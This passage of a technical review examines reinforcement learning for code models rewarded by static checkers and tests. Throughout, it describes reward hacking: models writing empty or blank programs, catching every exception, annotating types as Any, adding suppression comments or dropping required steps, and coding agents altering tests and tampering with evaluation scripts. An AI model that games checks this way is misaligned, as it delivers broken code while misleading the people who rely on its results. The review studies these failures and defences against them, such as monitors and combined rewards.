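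Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training brings out benchmark answers the model had memorized. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement or made the model worse. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also criticize the starting scores that several such papers use as baselines, and argue that training should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. That objection applies even more strongly to a comparison with no starting score.

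*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that coin-flip rewards improved results on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorized. But output format still mattered. Fifteen runs from the later stage of pretraining ended with at least 50% of answers correct under lenient marking, and all fifteen fell below 50% when marking also required the requested answer line.

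Their experiments with Python are closer to Ouyang and colleagues' comparison. They took four versions of the model OLMo-2 from late in its pretraining and trained each on MBPP problems, eight times with coin flips as the reward and four times with real tests. All 16 runs with tests ended between 16.5% and 27.0%. Of the 32 runs with coin flips, 19 ended at exactly 0%, but three ended above 10%, and the best two reached 19.0%. Real tests were clearly the better reward, but someone who ran each method only once could have seen coin flips do better.

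Shao and colleagues found that uninformative rewards helped Qwen models much more reliably than Llama or OLMo models, and they advise testing any new reward on several model families. This matters for DiffuCoder because Apple's *DiffuCoder-7B-Instruct* page lists Qwen2.5-7B as its base model. Shao and colleagues' experiments were in mathematics and used ordinary left-to-right models, so they don't prove that the same thing happened to DiffuCoder, but they do show that a higher score after training is weak evidence that the reward was informative.

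A better control would shuffle the Pylint scores among the ten programs for each problem. The rewards would vary as much as before, but a program's reward would no longer depend on its own code. If training with the real scores beat training with shuffled ones over several seeds, the difference would have to come from the code problems Pylint detects.

### Static rewards for writing unit tests

For some tasks, part of the goal is a static property. A useful unit test, for example, should normally contain an assertion, which states the expected result, and call the function it is meant to test. A tool can check both without running any code. In *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2024) trained a 12-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's Codex on such properties alone, a method they call reinforcement learning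 from static quality metrics (RLSQM).

The model wrote tests for about 62,000 C# methods from 82 open-source projects. An analyzer parses each test and gives −1 for invalid syntax. A valid test gets one point for each desired property it has, such as calling the right method or avoiding conditional statements, which make tests harder to understand. A second model learns to predict this score, and PPO uses its predictions as the reward.

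The best version was trained to call the right method and to avoid conditionals and exception handling. The table compares it with the original model on projects held out from training.

| Property of the generated tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an assertion | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Calls the method to be tested | 72.9% | 90.8% |
| Repeats an assertion | 2.77% | 0.55% |
| Contains a conditional or exception handling | 2.56% | 0.03% |

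The trained model wrote valid syntax 99.6% of the time, compared with at most 90% for the 2023 version of GPT-4. It also beat GPT-4 on every property in the table, though GPT-4 wrote more comments and more descriptive test names.

Assertions became more common although this version had no explicit reward for them. In the original model's tests, 34% of calls to the method under test were inside an assertion, so rewarding these calls probably encouraged assertions too. Adding more properties to the reward did not reliably help. The version trained on all four properties in the table did worse than several versions trained on two or three.

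When Steenhoek and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, it produced repeated assertions, repeated comments or empty tests. An empty test avoids the −1 for invalid syntax, and it earns a point if the reward includes avoiding conditionals. To guard against this, they began with supervised training on good examples, and during reinforcement learning they selected the version of the model with the best overall quality on separate validation projects.

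RLSQM shows that a static reward can teach a static property, but it does not show that the resulting tests work. Steenhoek and colleagues did not compile or run the tests, and they left compilation, passing rates and code coverage to other research. A test that calls a C# version of `mean_positive` on `[4, 0]` and expects 2.0 has every property the reward checks for, but it would pass on the faulty function and fail on the correct one. Masud and colleagues therefore recommend execution as the main reward for test generation.

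Neither RLSQM nor Ouyang and colleagues' comparison used the locations of the problems their tools found. Pylint prints a line number with every message, but the reward keeps only the total. A line-level version could put the error's share of the penalty on line 6 of `mean_positive`. The penalty for a missing docstring would have no obvious place, because the program contains no tokens for it.

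## How do models satisfy a checker without doing the task, and what prevents it?

An empty Python file has no syntax errors, type errors or security holes, so it passes static checks that only flag broken rules in existing code. A model rewarded for passing such a check can therefore earn the reward by writing less code instead of better code. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. Tests are harder to exploit this way because a program has to produce the right output to pass.

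### Blank text compiles

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) described this problem early on in *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*. Their method, CompCoder, trains the code model CodeGPT with a reward of +1 if its Python code compiles and −1 if it does not. They point out that a string of spaces also compiles, and that reinforcement learning is good at exploiting such loopholes. Cheating is even easier in code completion, because the given part of the program may already compile on its own.

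CompCoder has three safeguards. It penalizes the model for drifting from its earlier state, treats output that contains only whitespace as a failure, and sets a minimum length (96 tokens when the model writes a whole function). A minimum length alone would not be enough, because a model could reach it by writing comments.

With these safeguards, the share of 25-token completions that compiled rose from 46.84% to 94.48%. Their textual similarity to the original code barely changed (64.47 before, 64.53 after), so the model had evidently not switched to writing filler. Part of the gain came from a small network that selects the candidate it predicts is most likely to compile; reinforcement learning without this network reached 76.48%. Wang and colleagues did not remove the safeguards in these comparisons, so it is unknown how often the model would have written blank text without them. They also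 ran no tests, so the extra programs that compiled may not have worked.

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports early experiments in which a model learned to write empty programs or comments when it was trained only on whether an analyzer found defects in its code.

### Other ways to avoid a report

Deleting code is the simplest way to avoid diagnostics, but a model could also keep the code and hide its errors.

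| Method | Example in `mean_positive` | What it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting code | The body becomes `return 0.0` | Every diagnostic about the old body |
| Catching every exception | The body goes inside `try`, followed by `except Exception: return 0.0` | Crashes |
| Using the type `Any` | `def mean_positive(xs: Any) -> Any:` | Type errors involving `xs` or the result |
| Adding a suppression comment | `count += 1  # type: ignore` | mypy's diagnostics on that line |

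A model can satisfy a checker by deleting code instead of fixing it. *SLMFix* (Fu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 500 million parameters to repair other models' programs, including scripts in Ansible, a language for setting up computers. One script had to add an entry to a system file, update the list of available packages and install `wget`, but the repaired version only added the entry. Another had to install Docker and start it, but the repair left out the command to start it. The paper does not report how often this happened, and the small model may have dropped steps because it was bad at copying long scripts. But the reward did little to prevent these deletions, even though it included a comparison with a correct solution.

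Rewards based on running a program can directly encourage a model to catch every exception. On CodeRL's four-level scale, the original `mean_positive` earns −0.6 because it crashes. With the exception handler in the table, it returns 0.0 and fails the test, which earns −0.3. The handler raises the reward without bringing the program any closer to being correct, and it makes the error harder to find.

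Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, compared 955 files from coding agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project) with 955 files attributed to humans, matched by language and size. His scanner found 263 cases of suppressed exceptions in the agents' files and 185 in the human ones, a difference of 42%. A smaller comparison found the same ratio, but its agent files came from the same dataset. Parris suggests that training on human feedback causes the difference, because people rate a crash worse than a quietly wrong result. This is plausible, but his data cannot show it, because he designed the scanner to look for this pattern, the projects may differ in other ways, and he did not compare models before and after training.

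Tests may miss a suppressed exception too. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests and found that tests failed to reach error handling more consistently than any other part of the code. For some constructs, tests missed up to 86% of the code in Java and 81% in Python.

A model can satisfy a type checker without working out the correct types by annotating values as `Any`, because the checker allows every operation on a value of that type. TypeScript's equivalent is `any`. Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, counted its use in 545 agent and 269 human pull requests that involved types. Agents added it 2.16 times per pull request on average, and humans 0.24 times. Agents also more often used type assertions, which make the compiler accept a programmer's claim about a type without checking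 it.

The ninefold difference probably overstates how differently a typical agent behaves, because it is measured per pull request, not per line. The standardized effect was also fairly small (0.32), which suggests that a minority of pull requests with many additions raised the average. Agents removed `any` in many places too, and GitHub Copilot removed it more often than it added it. Lee and colleagues think agents put successful compilation ahead of type safety, but the data do not show whether training caused this.

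A model can silence a diagnostic without fixing the code by adding a suppression comment. Nobody appears to have measured how often models learn to do this from a static reward, so for now that is only a possibility. Some systems, however, instruct coding agents to do it. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) first has a model decide whether a warning is justified. If it isn't, the agent adds `//NOSONAR`, which hides every warning on that line. *AgenticTyper* (2026) lets agents suppress a TypeScript error when fixing it would change what the program does.

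Suppression comments, which tell a checker to ignore a warning, can make a model's code look cleaner than it is. Suppressing a false positive is legitimate, so counting these comments would not by itself measure reward hacking. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) runs linters and a security analyzer on code before and after each AI-written change. In such a comparison, a newly suppressed warning looks like a repaired one unless the tools ignore suppression comments. For training, the simplest precaution is to delete the comments before running the checker. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) removed them for a different reason, to keep them from influencing agents that read the code.

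AgenticTyper also guards against deletion. After each edit, it translates the TypeScript to JavaScript, which removes the types, and compares the result with the JavaScript from the original code. If the agent was only supposed to add types, any difference means it changed the program's behaviour. This check requires no tests, but it would not detect uses of `any`, and it only works when the code's behaviour is supposed to stay the same.

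### REAL combines a detector with tests

Yao and colleagues added unit tests to the reward after their model learned to write empty programs. Their method, REAL, trains with PPO and uses two kinds of static check. For general programming problems, mypy checks for missing type annotations and incompatible types. In one example, a temperature-conversion function declares the temperature as a string. mypy reports that the function has no declared return type and that the code divides a string by a number.

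Yao and colleagues built a data-flow detector that covers 18 kinds of security weakness. It first rewrites the program so that each variable receives a value only once, which makes values easier to follow. Like CodeQL, it then traces user input to risky operations, and it reports any path without a step that makes the input safe. It uses heuristics to recognize such steps, and it reports a problem if the heuristics are inconclusive.

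The quality reward $r_q$ is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise. The test reward $r_f$ is the share of unit tests passed. REAL combines them as

$$r=\alpha r_q+(1-\alpha)r_f,$$

and gives −1 to programs that do not run. The paper describes the two signals as averaged, so $\alpha$ is presumably 0.5. The location of a problem plays no part in the reward.

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes with each part of the reward alone and with both parts together. The table shows results for 519 problems selected from APPS and for SafeSQL, a set of 85 database tasks. They call their APPS selection "APPS+", but it is not StepCoder's dataset of the same name. "Clean" means the detector found nothing.

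| Training reward | APPS+, 0.5B: passes tests | Clean | APPS+, 7B: passes tests | Clean | SafeSQL, 7B: passes tests | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 64.7% | 88.2% |
| Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 56.5% | 94.4% | 63.5% | 100% |
| Tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 87.1% | 5.9% |
| Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 66.7% | 92.3% | 85.9% | 100% |

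With the quality reward alone, the smallest model produced clean code for all but one of the APPS+ problems, but the number it solved fell from 102 to 23. The 7B model lost only about 13 solutions, and the 3B model's solve rate fell only from 49.9% to 46.6%, so a quality reward without tests does not always make a model much worse at solving problems.

The difference may depend on how often a model's clean programs were correct before training. Only 23% of the 0.5B model's clean programs passed the tests, compared with 68% of the 7B model's. A reward for clean code therefore mostly reinforced wrong programs in the small model and correct ones in the large model. The small model's clean programs must also have become worse during training. If training had only made the existing kinds of clean program more common, the model would have solved about 23% of the problems instead of 4.4%.

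Training on tests alone had the opposite effect on SafeSQL. The 7B model solved 74 tasks instead of 55, but the number of programs without a reported vulnerability fell from 75 to 5. Pasting user input straight into a query gives the right answer on ordinary test input, so the tests did not penalize it. The combined reward kept nearly all the gain in correctness (73 tasks solved) and left no reported vulnerabilities. On both benchmarks, it was clearly the best at producing programs that pass both the tests and the detector.

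### The same detector gives the reward and the grade

All of REAL's quality results come from the same detector that supplied the training reward, so a score of 100% on SafeSQL means that the model learned to satisfy that detector. The programs may well be secure, but the model could also have learned patterns that the detector wrongly accepts as safe.

Another experiment has the same limitation. SafeSQL and SecCodePLT+, a broader set of security tasks, include safety tests that run a program to check for vulnerabilities. Yao and colleagues trained one version of each model with these tests instead of the detector. On SecCodePLT+, the detector found no problems in 47.0% of the programs from the 7B model trained this way, compared with 82.9% for the one trained on the detector. That gap is unsurprising, since a model should do better on the detector it was trained on. The model trained on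 the detector also passed more of the functional tests (75.6% against 63.4%), which is more convincing because the detector had no part in grading them.

The safety tests could have provided an independent grade for both models. A second analyzer would also help if it did not share the detector's rules of thumb. However, Yao and colleagues found CodeQL unexpectedly ineffective on SecCodePLT+, so a clean report from it would be weak evidence that the code is secure. The mypy results would be more informative with a count of how many new annotations are `Any`, or with mypy set to forbid it.

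Human reviewers could find problems that neither tests nor detectors cover. The evaluator METR asked software maintainers to review AI-written pull requests that had passed a benchmark's tests. LeadDev reports that the maintainers would have rejected between half and two thirds of them, depending on the model. They also rejected 32% of human patches known to be good, so a rejection does not always mean the code is wrong. A review of REAL's programs would need a similar comparison group of good human-written code.

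Acceptance rates from real projects are a poor substitute for such a review. Lee and colleagues found that projects had accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the human ones, but had rejected 42.6% of the agents' and 2.6% of the human ones. The rest were presumably still open. Among pull requests with a decision, projects accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the human ones.

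### Which program earns more?

A weighted sum removes the incentive to write nothing only if working code is the easier way to get a higher reward. The table applies REAL's rule, with equal weights, to four versions of `mean_positive`, with `count = 0` added where needed. Every test list contains a positive number, and half of the lists also contain a zero. The last column applies a stricter rule that gives a program the half point for clean code only if it passes every test.

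| Version of `mean_positive` | Weighted sum | Static credit only after all tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated, but the body is `return 0.0` | 0.50 | 0 |
| Annotated, `>=` remains | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Correct, without annotations | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correct and annotated | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the weighted sum, an annotated function that does nothing earns as much as a correct one without annotations, and the function with the wrong comparison earns more than both. The stricter rule ranks the correct programs first, but it gives almost no static signal to a model that rarely passes all the tests. In Ouyang and colleagues' comparison, a Pylint score looked most useful for just such a model. Yao and colleagues did not test the stricter rule, so there is no direct evidence that it trains better models.

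REAL's penalty of −1 for programs that do not run gives models an incentive to hide crashes. If a clean program crashes, adding a handler that catches every exception and returns a default value raises its reward to at least 0.5, provided that the detector does not flag the handler. A tool that penalizes overly broad handlers would reduce this incentive.

*SecureCodeRL* also uses a weighted sum, with 0.6 for its staged test reward and 0.4 for a score from the security linter Bandit. An empty program parses and runs but prints nothing, so under the published rules it gets a staged reward of 0.4 and a perfect security score of 1, for a total of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64. A program that passes every test but has the worst possible security score gets only 0.60, so a correct program with severe security findings can score below an empty one. If two programs have the same security score, the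 one that passes more tests always earns at least as much.

The experiment could not show whether the security score helps. The paper evaluated each version of the model on 20 problems, and Bandit found no security issues in any of the programs. If the same was true during training, the security score added the same 0.4 to every reward, so the model could not learn from it. The best version wrote valid syntax for 60% of the problems, compared with 45% before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on only one problem. It had also trained for longer than the other versions, which may explain its lead. The paper leaves experiments that remove individual parts of the reward to future work.

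Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models*, followed this with an evaluation on 100 problems. When the model trained first with an all-or-nothing test reward and then with partial credit, 63% of its programs had valid syntax and 9% passed at least one test. With partial credit from the start, only 27% had valid syntax. The all-or-nothing reward alone left the model worse than before reinforcement learning. The schedule seems to matter, but these comparisons test partial credit and do not isolate the effect of the security term.

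All these rules also depend on the tests being hard to cheat. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that coding agents in training altered tests in 3.7% of attempts and tampered with the evaluation scripts in 8.3%. In 4.3% of attempts, they retrieved an existing solution, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. The team added a judge that filters out badly specified tasks and a monitor that checks the agent's actions for cheating. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that agents solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share they solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. A similar monitor could also detect an agent that adds suppression comments or changes a linter's settings. The team expects any fixed reward to become less useful as models improve, so such monitors would need regular updates.

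### Shifting the weight from validity to meaning

SLMFix changes the weights during training. Its reward for program $p_i$ is

$$r_i=(1-r_{\text{pass}})\,v_i+r_{\text{pass}}\,s_i,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the program passes a static check and 0 if it does not, $s_i$ is its similarity to a reference solution (from 0 to 1), and $r_{\text{pass}}$ is the share of the current batch that passes the check. Fu and colleagues clamp $r_{\text{pass}}$ at 0.5 to avoid overemphasizing syntax, which presumably means that the formula never uses a value below 0.5.

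| Share of batch that passes | Weight on validity | Valid, similarity 0 | Valid, similarity 0.2 | Invalid, similarity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

When most of the model's programs are invalid, a valid program that barely resembles the reference gets a higher reward than an invalid one that is close to it. Once 70% are valid, the order reverses. The reward for a meaningless valid program therefore falls as the model improves. If the model starts producing more invalid programs, the weight on validity rises again.

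Fu and colleagues compared the combined reward with each of its parts on Ansible, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Reward | Passes the static check | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Validity only | 98.99% | 0.206 |
| Similarity only | 22.48% | 0.405 |
| Both, with shifting weights | 94.30% | 0.346 |

The combination is clearly better than either part alone. But the comparison does not include a fixed weighting, such as one half for each part, so it is unclear whether the shift itself helps.

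The similarity score is a weak stand-in for tests. For Ansible, it measures how many of the reference's settings also occur in the model's script, so unnecessary steps don't lower the score. It also undervalues correct scripts that take a different approach. Fu and colleagues found that only 38.4% of the Ansible scripts that passed real tests had a similarity of 0.8 or more. On Lean programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, SLMFix's repairs raised the share that passed the static check from 16% to 75%, but the average similarity to the reference fell from 0.088 to 0.064.

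RLCF's discriminator also keeps the model from writing meaningless code that compiles. CompCoder's network could not do this, because it only predicts whether a program compiles, and blank text would pass.

### Limiting how far the model can drift

CompCoder's penalty for drifting is common in reinforcement learning. It replaces the reward $r(y)$ of a program $y$ with

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)},$$

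where $\pi$ is the current model, $\rho$ is the reference model (usually the model before reinforcement learning) and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A program loses reward if the current model writes it more often than the reference model did. If training finds the best possible policy $\pi^*$ under this reward, then for any two programs $a$ and $b$

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\rho(a)}{\rho(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

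Blank text and a real program that compiles both earn +1, so the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. If the reference model writes blank text 0.1% of the time and 70% of its output compiles, only about 0.14% of the trained model's output will be blank, even if all of it compiles. Without the penalty, all output that compiles is rewarded equally, and training can favor blank text because it always compiles.

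The protection is much weaker when cheating earns a higher reward than honest work. If a trick adds 0.5 to the reward and $\beta$ is 0.1, it becomes about 148 times as common relative to honest programs. CompCoder also replaces its reference model during training, so this increase could multiply with each replacement. A larger $\beta$ would suppress the trick but also slow useful learning. Neither CompCoder nor REAL has an experiment that isolates this penalty, though many training methods include it.

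### A checker's false positives become habits

A checker's false positives depend on patterns in the code, so they push the model in a consistent direction, unlike random noise. The model can learn to avoid those patterns even when they are correct.

Suppose a model can write a correct line in two ways and uses the first 90% of the time, but a linter wrongly flags the first way and lowers its reward by 0.1. Under the formula for the best policy, if $\beta$ is 0.05, the ratio of the first to the second falls from 9:1 to about 1.2:1, so the model uses the first way only 55% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.02, the model uses it only about 6% of the time. The tests cannot correct this bias because both versions pass.

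Some biases of this kind are harmless or even useful. Yao and colleagues built a detector that reports doubtful cases, partly to steer the model toward code that is easier to analyze. The detector may reject a safe query that was built from text, and the model then learns to pass user input to the database separately from the query, which is good practice.

Other biases can hide errors. Pylint gives a false positive when a variable is assigned under one `if guarded():` and used under a second. A model can avoid the warning by setting the variable to `None` at the start. But if `guarded()` returns false the first time and true the second, the program may continue with `None` instead of stopping because the variable was never assigned.

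GRPO can magnify a tiny penalty. Suppose all eight programs for a task pass every test, but a false positive lowers the reward of four of them from 1.00 to 0.99. The mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the four flagged programs have an advantage of −1 and the others +1, the same as if the penalty had been 0.5. As a model gets better at passing the tests, the programs in more of its groups will differ only in their static scores, so false positives will determine more of the updates. Leaving out the division would keep the advantages proportional to the penalty, at −0.005 and +0.005 in this example.
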